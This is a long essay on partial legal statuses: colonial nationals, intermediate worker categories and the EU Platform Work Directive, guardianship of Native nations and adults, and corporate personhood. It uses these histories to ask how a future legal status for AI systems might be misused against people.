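The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of citizenship covers people born "in the United States". In 1898 the country acquired Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain, and the peace treaty left the civil rights and political status of the native inhabitants to Congress. In the Insular Cases, a series of decisions that began in 1901, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed this. The best known, *Downes v. Bidwell*, was about customs duties on oranges shipped from Puerto Rico to New York. Justice Edward White argued that some territories belonged to the United States without being incorporated into it, and that only certain fundamental constitutional rights applied there. The Court later adopted his view.

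The inhabitants became nationals, who owed allegiance to the United States and were neither aliens nor citizens. The status had some value. In 1904 the Court held that immigration officials could not turn away Isabel González, a Puerto Rican woman arriving in New York, as an alien. It avoided deciding whether she was a citizen.

Filipinos' position as American nationals was insecure. They could move freely to the mainland, one of the main benefits they received in return for American authority over them. But in 1934 Congress promised the Philippines independence and immediately limited Filipino immigration to 50 people a year, although the islands stayed under American rule until 1946.

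The treaty shows that American leaders wanted to rule the islands without promising citizenship even before any judge had approved this, and several of the judges openly described the inhabitants as alien races. But the Insular Cases made such rule possible by providing a middle category. Without it, the government would have had to either admit the inhabitants as citizens or give up the territory.

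Puerto Ricans did not gain every constitutional protection when Congress made them citizens in 1917. In *Balzac v. Porto Rico* (1922), the Supreme Court held that they still had no constitutional right to a jury trial in the island's courts, because that right depended on the territory's status rather than their citizenship, and Puerto Rico remained unincorporated.

American Samoa is the main surviving case. Its chiefs ceded the islands to the United States in 1900 and 1904, and Congress has never made the people born there citizens at birth. They carry US passports and may live and work anywhere in the country. But if they move to a state, they cannot vote in federal elections or take jobs reserved for citizens until they naturalise, which involves a fee and a test. John Fitisemanu, a Utah resident born in American Samoa, sued with others for recognition as a citizen by birth. He won in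 a federal district court in 2019 but lost on appeal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

American Samoa's government opposed him. Families there own most of the land communally under the authority of chiefs called *matai*, and the law restricts people with little Samoan ancestry from buying it. Only *matai* can sit in the upper house of the legislature. Samoan leaders fear that birthright citizenship would help opponents challenge these arrangements as unequal treatment under the Constitution. They also argue that the islanders should decide their own status instead of having a mainland court impose it.

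The fear about land is plausible but uncertain, because a federal appeals court in 1990 upheld similar limits on land sales in the Northern Mariana Islands, another Pacific territory, where people are US citizens. The argument from consent is stronger, because American rule over American Samoa began without a popular vote and a court ruling on citizenship would not involve one either. It is less convincing as an answer to Fitisemanu, since denying him a vote in Utah does little to protect communal land in the Pacific. Congress could largely address both concerns by letting each national become a citizen on request, without the fee or the test.

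### Between employee and contractor

Racism and empire explain so much of what happened in these cases that the effect of the legal category itself is hard to isolate. Employment law offers a better comparison, because several countries started with the same two categories and added different versions of a third. Employees have rights such as a minimum wage, paid leave and protection from unfair dismissal. Independent contractors, whom the law treats as running their own businesses, traditionally have few or none of these. Cherry and Aloisi (2017), in *"Dependent Contractors" in the Gig Economy*, studied what happened when Italy, Spain and Canada created a category between the two.

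Italy's intermediate category of worker began in 1973 with a law meant to help the weakest contractors. The law applied to people who worked personally and continuously for a client and coordinated their work with the client's business. It gave these "quasi-subordinate" workers access to the labour courts but none of an employee's substantive rights, such as sick leave, overtime pay and job security, so they cost much less than employees. Within a decade, businesses were using the category for people they would previously have hired as employees, and the number of quasi-subordinate workers rose sharply towards the end of the century.

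The Italian legislature spent twenty years trying to repair this. In 1995 it extended social security contributions to the group. A 2003 reform required each contract to be tied to a specific project, and a worker without a genuine project could claim employee status and back pay. A 2012 reform introduced minimum pay and barred projects that merely repeated the company's core business or consisted of routine tasks. The Jobs Act of 2015 abolished project work and made employment the normal status. It also extended employment law to collaborations that the client organises, and in 2020 Italy's highest court used that rule to protect Foodora delivery riders.

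Spain made the opposite choice in 2007, giving economically dependent self-employed workers, known by the acronym TRADE, paid holidays, limits on working hours, compensation for wrongful termination and collective bargaining. To qualify, workers had to earn at least 75% of their income from one client, declare their status to that client and register it. Official employment records showed fewer than 16,000 TRADE workers in 2014, although the national statistics institute counted 258,000. Even the higher figure was only 12.5% of self-employed people without staff. Cherry and Aloisi think the cost and paperwork led businesses to keep dependent workers as ordinary contractors.

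Canada's version came from a 1965 article by the labour lawyer Harry Arthurs. He had noticed that plumbers, craftsmen and other tradespeople were setting up one-person businesses and working almost full-time for a single company. They depended on it much as employees did but had no right to unionise. From the 1970s, Canadian legislatures adopted his term "dependent contractor" and included it in the definition of "employee". Ontario's 1995 labour relations law, for example, covers people who supply their own tools or vehicles if their economic dependence makes them more like employees than contractors.

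This drafting choice explains most of the difference. An Italian company saved money by moving an employee into the middle category, but a Canadian company gained nothing under the collective bargaining laws by calling an employee a dependent contractor, because both had the same rights. The Canadian category could therefore only bring in contractors and give them more rights. It was narrower than its name suggests because it began with the right to organise, and it may miss people who divide their time among several apps.

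Cherry and Aloisi compare laws and do not estimate how many Italians lost protection. Italy also differed from Canada in other ways, such as how hard it was to dismiss an employee. Businesses also disguise employees as independent contractors where there is no middle tier. Spanish construction companies did so before 2007, and drivers across the United States have accused Uber of it. Without the 1973 law, some Italian companies would have called the same workers independent contractors. But that label was riskier to use for people who worked continuously under a company's coordination, since a court could easily recognize it as false. The new category described their work accurately but still denied them an employee's rights. The sequence of reforms also fits this account, because Italian legislators kept narrowing the difference in cost and then changed the default.

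A middle tier can help people even when it costs companies less than employment. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed. Because Uber had treated them as self-employed, they gained a minimum wage and paid holidays, though not protection from unfair dismissal. Drivers with employment contracts would have lost rights if they had been moved into the same category.

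The economists Seth Harris and Alan Krueger proposed a similar status for American gig workers in 2015. These "independent workers" could have bargained collectively and sued for discrimination, but would have had no minimum wage or overtime pay. Harris and Krueger argued that nobody could tell which app a driver was working for while waiting for a job. Cherry and Aloisi reply that the apps record workers' time more closely than any earlier employer could. They suggest asking instead which of an employee's rights would be inappropriate for the new group. Leaving out a right without a good reason just saves the employer money.

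They would presume that most gig workers above a small threshold of hours or earnings are employees. The Venice labour lawyer Adalberto Perulli finds that courts in several countries have moved in a similar direction by interpreting "employee" more broadly, though not all have.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, also avoids a third category. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Courts and agencies must look at how the work is actually done, whatever label the company chose for the contract. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the worker, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to disprove it rather than the worker having to prove it.

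Some of the directive's protections apply to both employees and contractors, so a company cannot avoid them by reclassifying workers. Both groups have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and only a human may suspend or close their accounts.

The presumption is weaker than it first appears. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025) points out that every draft contained a single presumption for the whole EU, while the final text requires each country to write its own, based on its own idea of employment. The presumption need not apply to tax or social security. Wray (2026) warns in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, that a badly drafted version could be less useful to workers than no special law. For instance, a country could make workers satisfy a long list of criteria before the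 presumption applied.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Unions say some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing labour law, Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully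 and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that one in five has the wrong status. Lawsuits can correct a worker's status, but slowly. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are still seeking about €450 million from the company. The rider who brought that case had signed a TRADE contract, so even Spain's more generous category could be applied to someone who should have been an employee.

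Companies can also change who employs a worker without changing the worker's status. In German food delivery, riders often work for subcontractors instead of the platform. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ riders directly. The directive requires that people hired through an intermediary have the same protection as those hired by the platform, with shared liability "where appropriate".

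### Could an AI status be used on people?

Companies and governments could use an AI status in this way only if it could apply to human beings, if they gained by applying it and had enough control over the label to do so, and if the people affected had no quick way to challenge the decision.

An AI status would probably meet the condition about gain, because most of the proposed statuses include no minimum wage, rest periods or protection from dismissal, and so would be cheaper than employment. But every current proposal fails the condition about membership. A statute that gives contract rights to AI systems does not allow an employer to register a warehouse worker as an AI system, just as letters patent could not make an Englishman a denizen. Italian businesses could relabel employees as quasi-subordinate workers because the two might do the same job in the same office, and a court had to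 study the relationship to tell them apart, which is much harder than telling a person from a computer program.

Careless drafting could weaken that barrier. If a legislature defined the status by function, for example as covering any "agent" that carries out tasks under automated direction, it could arguably include a courier whose app assigns every delivery. Expressly limiting the status to software and machines would prevent this with almost no downside.

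People whose work supports an AI system, such as the remote operators who steer some delivery robots and the contractors who check or correct AI output, are more exposed. If the AI system, or a company it managed, were a legal person, the business that profits could claim that these people supply services to that legal person and have no relationship with the business. This is the German subcontracting problem with a different intermediary. The workers would keep all their basic rights, but they might have no employer worth suing. The directive's definition of an intermediary includes any legal person, so European law would already cover some of these arrangements, provided that national governments enforce it.

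Legislators could also model a legal status for people on one designed for AI. Constitutional citizenship and human rights law protect against this where they give people immunity from such changes, but legislators can change many employment rights by an ordinary vote. A new category of human worker modelled on AI agents is therefore easier to imagine than a new category of citizen, although it would still require a separate law that explicitly applied to people.

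Replacing workers with AI does not change their legal status. A company can already dismiss a driver and buy a driverless van, which the law treats as ordinary property. If an AI status required insurance or other payments for each system, replacing workers would become slightly more expensive.

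## Protection that gives the protector control: wards and guardians

Denizens and colonial nationals had less than full membership because governments did not want to give them more. Guardianship, by contrast, is meant to protect people whom a court or legislature considers unable to manage alone, by putting a guardian in charge of their affairs. The ward usually keeps rights such as ownership, but the guardian gains the powers that go with them. A guardian who can profit from using those powers has a conflict of interest, and the ward has lost many of the ordinary ways to object.

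### Native nations as wards

In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on Cherokee land. The Court could hear the case only if the Cherokee were a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall instead called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relations to the United States "resemble that of a ward to his guardian". He used the comparison to help explain why the Cherokee could not sue there as a foreign nation. It did not yet give Congress power to govern them. A year later, the Court held that Georgia could not extend its laws over the tribe.

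Federal officials continued to deal with tribes mostly by treaty until Congress ended the practice in 1871. In 1885 Congress gave courts outside the tribe jurisdiction over murder and six other serious crimes between Native people on reservations. Two men charged over a killing on the Hoopa Valley Reservation in California challenged the law. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court agreed with them that the constitutional power to regulate commerce with the tribes could not support a criminal code, but it upheld the law on other grounds. It reasoned that the tribes were "wards of the nation" and that from their weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". The justices admitted that the government's own conduct had largely caused this weakness, so it gained authority from a dependence it had helped to create.

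They wrote that the people of the surrounding states were often the tribes' "deadliest enemies", and this danger was real. They denied the states authority over tribal members on reservations, which gave the tribes some protection against California but left them with very little against Congress.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader in what is now Oklahoma, tested whether a treaty could limit the federal government's power as guardian. Under the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, a sale of shared reservation land was valid only if three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and give up the rest, roughly two million acres, for $2 million. The local federal agent, who was promised land under the same agreement, certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough.

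The Secretary of the Interior later checked a payment roll from early 1893 and found 639 men aged 21 or over, so the agreement was 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre when the real price was about a dollar. Congress approved the sale in 1900, in a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The bill did remove the agent's land, and it set aside 480,000 acres for shared grazing after the tribes objected that they could not live by farming small plots.

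In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to examine the signatures or the alleged fraud. It presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment" of the wards' property. The Court said that anyone injured by the law should ask Congress for redress. In Hohfeld's terms, the tribes had claims to their land against everybody else, but no immunity against the guardian's power to dispose of it.

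### Land lost under allotment

The Kiowa sale was part of a national policy called allotment. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, for individuals and families. Supporters believed private property would turn Native people into settled farmers, and many also wanted the remaining land for white settlers, railways and mines. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the law treated the new owners as "incompetent" to handle their land. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could use it but needed federal approval to sell or lease it.

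Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended. The government bought or took over about 60 million of those acres as "surplus" for settlers and companies. The Foundation attributes the loss of another 27 million to later laws that loosened the restrictions on individual plots. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the total loss at more than 86 million acres, over 60% of the land Native people still had.

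The government used its power as guardian to dispose of the surplus land, but many of the later losses followed when it withdrew protection. From 1906, the Secretary of the Interior could declare an owner competent without the owner's consent or knowledge. The plot then became taxable, and some owners lost their land at tax auctions while believing it was still in trust. The trust had therefore protected individual owners while it lasted. A finding of competence could harm them as much as a finding of incompetence, because officials controlled both.

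Demand for Native land predated wardship. The Osage alone had given up more than 90 million acres in three treaties between 1808 and 1825, long before *Kagama*. But treaties required someone to sign, and *Lone Wolf* removed that obstacle. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, allotment was already under way before the decision, which "spurred a frenzy" of it. Wardship seems to have been a means of taking land rather than the original cause, but it made the taking much easier. Congress stopped allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining plots in trust, which ended the worst of the losses, though most of the lost land was not recovered. Since the trust continued, the immediate cause of the losses must have been how the guardian chose to use its power.

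### The guardians of Osage oil

The Osage Nation, by then in Oklahoma, accepted allotment in 1906 on the condition that the tribe kept the oil and gas under its reservation. Each member received an equal share of the income, called a headright. The American Bar Association counts 2,226 of these shares. In the early 1920s a single headright paid about $8,600 to $13,400 a year, and the Osage became some of the richest people in the world.

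In 1912, Congress gave the local county court authority over Osage estates, and the court appointed guardians, often lawyers and businessmen, for people it considered incompetent. A 1921 law automatically freed adults of less than half Indian ancestry from federal restrictions on managing their property, while other adults needed a certificate of competency.

The Dakota writer Zitkala-Sa, who investigated these guardianships, attended a hearing in Osage County in November 1923 at which Martha Axe Roberts tried to have her guardian, L. T. Hill, removed. Roberts was a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. She told Zitkala-Sa that Hill made her buy everything at his store, where he sold her worn blankets at full price. Hill had charged her estate $2,750 for eight months of gasoline, and his father-in-law sold gasoline. When her baby fell ill, Hill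 refused to release any of her money, and the child died. Hill's lawyer at the hearing was the former judge who had appointed him and approved the gasoline bill. The court dismissed Roberts's request within half an hour.

*Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a 1924 report that Zitkala-Sa helped to write and the Indian Rights Association, a reform group, published, explains why judges would not remove bad guardians. Judges promised guardianships to people who could get them elected, then needed the same people for re-election (quoted in Verified News Network's *Death of 7-year-old Ledcie Stechi highlights the injustice of the guardianship system*). Guardians could also be relatives with something to gain. A register in the National Archives lists Ernest Burkhart, who took part in a plot to murder his wife's family for their headrights, as guardian of his Osage children.

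Zitkala-Sa was campaigning for new laws and relied partly on what Roberts told her. Still, a government study estimated that about 600 guardians had caused $8 million to go missing by the end of 1924. The Interior Department brought 25 lawsuits against guardians that year, and all the defendants settled. Warren Moorehead, another critic of the guardians, thought there was little incentive to change the system because judges, bankers and storekeepers also profited from it, according to Verified News Network's *Native rights advocates sounded the alarm on dying children*.

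In 1925 Congress required the Interior Secretary's approval before a court could appoint a guardian for a restricted Osage, as the University of Oklahoma College of Law notes. Federal officials also gained more control over spending, but the exploitation continued. In the five years from 1926, slightly more than a thousand restricted Osage paid $2.3 million in medical bills, which the officials approved without reviewing the charges. Swindlers had also taken land and money from Osage who had certificates of competency, so some theft would have happened without guardians. Guardians, however, did not have to deceive the owner as swindlers did, and needed only the approval of a friendly judge.

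### Under guardianship and unable to vote

In 1924, Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States. Peter Porter and Rudolph Johnson, two Pima men from the Gila River Reservation in Arizona, tried to register for the 1928 election, but the county recorder refused. Arizona's constitution denied the vote to anyone "under guardianship, non compos mentis or insane", and in *Porter v. Hall* (1928) the state's supreme court ruled two to one that this clause covered the two men.

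The majority reasoned that the three phrases shared the purpose of excluding everyone who could not manage their own affairs. It quoted a long line of federal decisions, including *Cherokee Nation* and *Kagama*, that called Native Americans wards. The majority was also troubled that federal law, not state law, governed much of life on the reservation, and thought that nobody should help make laws they need not obey. Chief Justice Ross dissented, pointing out that Marshall had written only that the relationship "resembles" guardianship, and that the voting bar required an actual guardianship established after a court hearing.

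Twenty years later the same court agreed with Ross. Frank Harrison, a war veteran, and Harry Austin, both from the Fort McDowell Reservation, had tried to register to vote near Phoenix. In *Harrison v. Laveen* (1948), Justice Levi Udall wrote that later judges had taken Marshall's comparison literally. A guardian has custody of the ward and decides where the ward lives, but no federal official had this power over either man. The United States joined the case to deny that it was their guardian. Udall added that courts had called sailors "wards" more often than Native Americans, and nobody had tried to stop sailors from voting. Arizona had 24,317 Native Americans over 21 at the 1940 census.

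Most of these histories lack a comparison case, but this one has North Dakota. Its constitution had the same clause, and Native Americans there had the same federal status, but its supreme court had rejected the same argument in 1920. Being a federal ward therefore did not by itself take away anyone's right to vote. To deny Native Americans the vote, Arizona's judges had to extend the federal metaphor of wardship to a state law written for other people, and they had a policy reason for wanting to.

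The ruling removed wardship as an obstacle to voting, but the exclusion of Native Americans had deeper causes. Arizona kept its English literacy test, and most Native Americans in the state still could not vote, according to a timeline by the Inter Tribal Council of Arizona (2026). Literacy tests were not banned until 1970. The ruling also did nothing for people who really had guardians, since Udall protected Native voters by distinguishing them from that group. Watkins, an Arizona lawyer, reports that guardians of adult relatives have received conflicting advice about their relatives' voting rights.

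### Immigrants, territories and unreviewable power

Lawyers use the term plenary power for the broad authority over Native nations that *Kagama* and *Lone Wolf* recognised. Congress acquired similar authority over immigrants. In 1888 it barred Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, including those who had left with official permission to come back. Chae Chan Ping was at sea when the law passed, and officials turned him away in California. *Status Manipulation in Chae Chan Ping v. United States* quotes the Supreme Court's 1889 ruling that Congress's decision to exclude foreigners is "conclusive upon all its departments and officers", which includes judges. The Court also gave Congress wide power over overseas territories in the Insular Cases.

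These doctrines may have a shared history. In 1936, the Court held that the government's powers in foreign affairs do not depend on the text of the Constitution. Sarah Cleveland's *The Plenary Power Background of Curtiss-Wright* and her longer 2002 article trace that idea to nineteenth-century decisions about Native nations, immigrants and territories. Maggie Blackhawk's *Federal Indian Law as Paradigm Within Public Law* (2019) follows the influence of federal Indian law further, into treaties, war powers and judicial review. If Cleveland and Blackhawk are right, a status justified as protection for one group weakened the legal position of others.

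Some of the borrowing is plain in the opinions, but there the Court took arguments from cases about territories and immigrants and applied them to Native nations, which is the reverse of a spillover from wardship. In *Kagama* the Court relied on earlier cases about Florida and Utah as territories. *Lone Wolf* cites the ruling against Chae Chan Ping to show that Congress may override a treaty. Justice Edward White wrote the *Lone Wolf* opinion two years after he proposed the doctrine of unincorporated territories.

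Scholars have also offered rival explanations. Bradley (2025) argues that American law has long presumed that the nation holds all the powers international law gives sovereign states. That presumption could have produced each doctrine independently. Padilla-Babilonia (2024), in *Sovereignty and Dependence in the American Empire*, proposes a different common cause, the colonial belief that "dependent peoples" could not govern themselves. That belief explains the treatment of tribes and territories better than the treatment of Chinese immigrants, whom Congress wanted to keep out rather than look after. Nikolas Bowie and Norah Rast maintain that the 1889 ruling was narrow and that judges expanded it in the early twentieth century.

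There is therefore good evidence that judges reused arguments across the three groups, but only weak evidence that immigrants or islanders would have had more rights if nobody had called Native Americans wards. Wardship probably gave judges one more precedent for a conclusion they could have reached without it.

### Duties that the guardian owes

The trust relationship also gave tribes enforceable protections. In 1919 the Supreme Court let the federal government, as guardian, sue an Oklahoma county that was deliberately overtaxing the Osage. In 1921 it held that outsiders had to respect federal restrictions on leasing Osage land. Both rulings protected Native property from neighbours and state officials, whom the Court had described as a threat in 1886.

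Tribes later won claims against their guardian, the federal government, as well. The Sioux treaty had the same three-quarters rule as the Kiowa treaty, but in 1877 Congress took the Black Hills of South Dakota without the required signatures. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of $17.1 million plus interest and declined to apply the presumption it had used in *Lone Wolf*, that Congress had acted in good faith. In a 1983 case about badly managed timber on the Quinault Reservation, the Court held that the government owed damages because federal law had given it such thorough control of the forest. The Court had reasoned in the opposite direction in 1886, when it derived the government's power from its duty to protect.

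In 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its handling of individual Native Americans' trust accounts, and in 2011 it paid the Osage Nation $380 million over mismanaged funds. Congress has also used its broad power in ways that tribes support. For example, a 1978 law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023 favours placing Native children with Native families.

These gains have limits. Most successful claims end in money, often generations later, and the Sioux have refused their award because they want the land. Courts also enforce only duties they can find in a treaty, statute or regulation. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Navajo Nation's treaty did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure water for the reservation.

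### Guardianship of adults today

Modern guardianship is supposed to depend on evidence about an individual, unlike Native wardship, which applied to whole peoples. A judge finds that an adult cannot make certain decisions, usually because of dementia, intellectual disability, mental illness or brain injury, and appoints a relative, a professional or a public agency to make them. The usual estimate is that 1.3 million adults in the United States have guardians or conservators (the term many states use for guardians who manage money), who control at least $50 billion. These figures are rough because many states do not keep reliable counts.

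For the same reason, nobody knows how common abuse is. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found hundreds of allegations against guardians over two decades. In 20 closed cases, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under false identities, one with bad credit and another with a dead person's social security number, and succeeded in all four. The auditors chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so the results illustrate how abuse happens but can't be used to estimate its frequency.

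April Parks, a professional guardian in Las Vegas, used emergency court orders to take control of older people, moved them out of their homes and billed their estates. A court sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison in 2019. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship in California from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her money for most of that time. Her estate paid both her own lawyers and those who defended the arrangement. As in the Osage guardianships, the guardians in both cases could pay themselves or their allies from the ward's funds, and the ward had to ask a court to intervene.

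Guardians also prevent harm. A person with advanced dementia may sign away a house to a stranger or refuse treatment for a simple infection, and somebody needs the authority to stop this. Guardianship should be compared with what would happen without it, which may be an honest relative helping informally or a dishonest one with access to the person's bank card. Few studies make that comparison.

### Supported decision-making

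The main legal challenge to guardianship is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges governments to provide the support they may need to exercise it. Legal capacity includes both holding rights and having the power to act in law, so a guardian who takes over that power is a problem under Article 12 even if the ward formally keeps every right. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence.

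In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace guardianship. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's interests. Some governments disagree. Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances, and the United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. But Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, and Colombia followed in 2019.

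Supported decision-making is the usual alternative to guardianship. A person chooses supporters who explain a contract or a medical treatment, help compare the options and communicate the choice. The person still makes the decision, so the supporters gain no legal power. In 2015 Texas became the first American state to recognise supported decision-making agreements by statute, and many others have since passed similar laws.

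The evidence on supported decision-making is encouraging but thin. A pilot in Massachusetts followed nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities. Evaluators found that participants grew more confident and that others respected their decisions, and reported no abuse. A court ended one participant's guardianship. But results from nine volunteers with willing supporters tell us little about how the method would work for an isolated person with dementia. The law professor Nina Kohn and two colleagues warned in 2013 that there was almost no evidence on whether it improves decisions, and that a supporter can manipulate someone without the court oversight that a guardian faces. Their concern is fair, although court oversight of guardians has a weak record.

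### Who would control an AI ward?

If an AI system remained ordinary property, its developer would already control it and would gain little by becoming its guardian. Guardianship becomes valuable to the developer once the system can own assets, make contracts or sue, and the law lets a guardian exercise those powers on the system's behalf. The developer could then use rights that it did not have as an owner.

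Suppose a statute protected a system's continued operation and made the developer its guardian. If a regulator or an injured customer sought to have the system shut down, the developer could oppose the shutdown in both the system's name and its own, and present its commercial interest as the ward's welfare. It could also pay itself from the system's assets by selling it computing power, much as Hill made Roberts shop at his store. That would leave less money for the system's creditors. It would also weaken Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI system would have little reason to keep the peace if the developer controlled its property.

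Supported decision-making would be a poor check on a developer because it relies on the ward having preferences independent of the supporter's. A developer trains the system and can change what it says it wants, which gives the developer more influence than any human guardian has over an adult. Even an honest developer could have trouble telling the system's preferences from the effects of its own training choices.

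A government guardian would have less to gain from sales, and could act against a developer that mistreated or misused a system. But its duty to protect could become a general power to govern, as it did in the reasoning of *Kagama*. Officials responsible for a system's welfare could claim access to the servers it runs on and to people's private conversations with it, or decide who may use it. They would meet more resistance than the government did in 1886, because developers and users can vote and courts enforce constitutional limits on searches. Most Native Americans could not vote then, and the courts deferred to Congress.

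The word "guardian" could itself cause trouble, because existing laws attach consequences to it. Arizona's judges took the vote from thousands of citizens by treating a comparison to guardianship as a legal fact. Courts used to overriding an AI ward's stated wishes as unreliable might apply the same reasoning to a person with dementia. To do so, a judge would have to ignore the difference between a trained output and a human being's will, which Article 12 requires governments to respect.

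## Organisations claiming rights written for people: corporations

American judges have given corporations rights by deciding that constitutional words such as "citizen" and "person" cover them. Corporations include colleges and charities as well as businesses. In *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, Scherer (2016) says corporate personhood could one day be a model for AI, and notes that corporations began with contract and property rights and gained others over time. Courts granted many of those rights. An AI status that began with the same commercial powers could grow in the same way, and legislators cannot overturn a constitutional ruling by an ordinary vote.

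### The first corporate rights

In 1805 Georgia taxed the local branch of the Bank of the United States, a private company that Congress had chartered. The bank refused to pay, and a tax collector seized two boxes of its silver. The bank wanted to sue him in federal court, where it expected more sympathy than from Georgia's judges, but the Constitution allowed this only if the dispute was between "Citizens" of different states. *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) describes how Chief Justice Marshall, in 1809, looked past the bank to its members, who were citizens, and let the bank assert their right to sue. Dred Scott later sued under the same clause, and the Supreme Court held that he was not a citizen.

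*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) protected corporations against the legislatures that governed them. New Hampshire had rewritten the college's charter, a grant from the British Crown, to bring the college under state control. Chief Justice Marshall held that the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The state's voters lost power, because their representatives could no longer change the charter without the college's consent. Other states soon responded by reserving the power to amend every new charter.

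In a classic statement of the narrow view of corporations, Marshall's opinion also describes a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the properties that its charter gives it (quoted in Coates, 2015, *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*). On this view, a bank chartered to lend money would have no claim to freedom of speech or religion.

Judges could therefore treat a corporation as an artificial being or as a group of people. Winkler finds that the idea that corporations are people in their own right more often limited corporate rights than expanded them, though critics often blame those rights on it. In 1839, for instance, the Supreme Court treated a bank as a separate legal entity and concluded that it could not claim its members' privileges as citizens. Corporations made larger gains when judges treated them as associations and let them use their members'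 rights. *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (Blair and Pollman, 2015) also concludes that the Court has long derived corporate rights from the people involved.

### Santa Clara and its headnote

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 forbids states to deny any "person" due process or the equal protection of the laws. Congress wrote it to protect people freed from slavery. In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had helped draft it, told the Supreme Court that the drafters had chosen "person" over "citizen" to include corporations. He was representing the Southern Pacific Railroad, and he produced an unpublished journal of the drafting committee as proof. Winkler shows that the story was false. The Court never decided that case, but the railroad soon returned to the Court in another.

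In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the railroad objected that California let individuals, but not railroads, deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment applied to corporations, because they all thought it did. The Court avoided the question in its written opinion and ruled for the railroad because state officials had wrongly included the value of its fences in the assessment. The Court's reporter, whom Quartz identifies as a former railroad executive, then printed Waite's remark in the headnote, a summary that has no legal force.

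Winkler blames the reporter for misrepresenting the remark as part of the decision, but Waite had confirmed in a letter that the reporter's note was accurate enough and had let him decide whether to print it. Atkinson (2022), in *Frankenstein's Baby*, better explains why the justices saw nothing left to argue about. Over the previous decade, federal judges in California had ruled for Chinese immigrants and corporations in a series of cases, often brought by the same lawyers. The lawyers presented shareholders as another persecuted group, and the judges accepted that one principle protected both "the despised laborer from China" and "the envied master of millions". Within three years of *Santa Clara*, the Supreme Court had said in its own opinions that corporations were persons under the amendment. The headnote was useful to later lawyers, but corporations would almost certainly have won the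 point without it.

The 1886 decision deprived California's counties of tax revenue. Later decisions mainly hurt workers and consumers. Winkler lists laws the Court struck down in the following decades, including minimum wages, protections for collective bargaining and a rule on the weight of bread. Corporate personhood was not essential to those losses, however. Joseph Lochner, whose 1905 case gave the era its name, was an individual bakery owner challenging a limit on his employees' hours. If corporations had not been persons, their shareholders or managers could have brought many of the same claims, as some did.

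### Speech and religion

For decades the US Supreme Court protected corporations' property but mostly refused them the personal liberties that people had. The historians Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux, writing for the American Historical Association, stress that exceptions were rare. Newspapers won press freedom in the 1930s, and in 1978 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money on ballot campaigns unrelated to their business.

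*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended this to elections for public office. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for such campaigning. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they may spend unlimited amounts on it if they do not give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. It described corporations as associations of citizens and reasoned that voters are entitled to hear political speech whatever its source.

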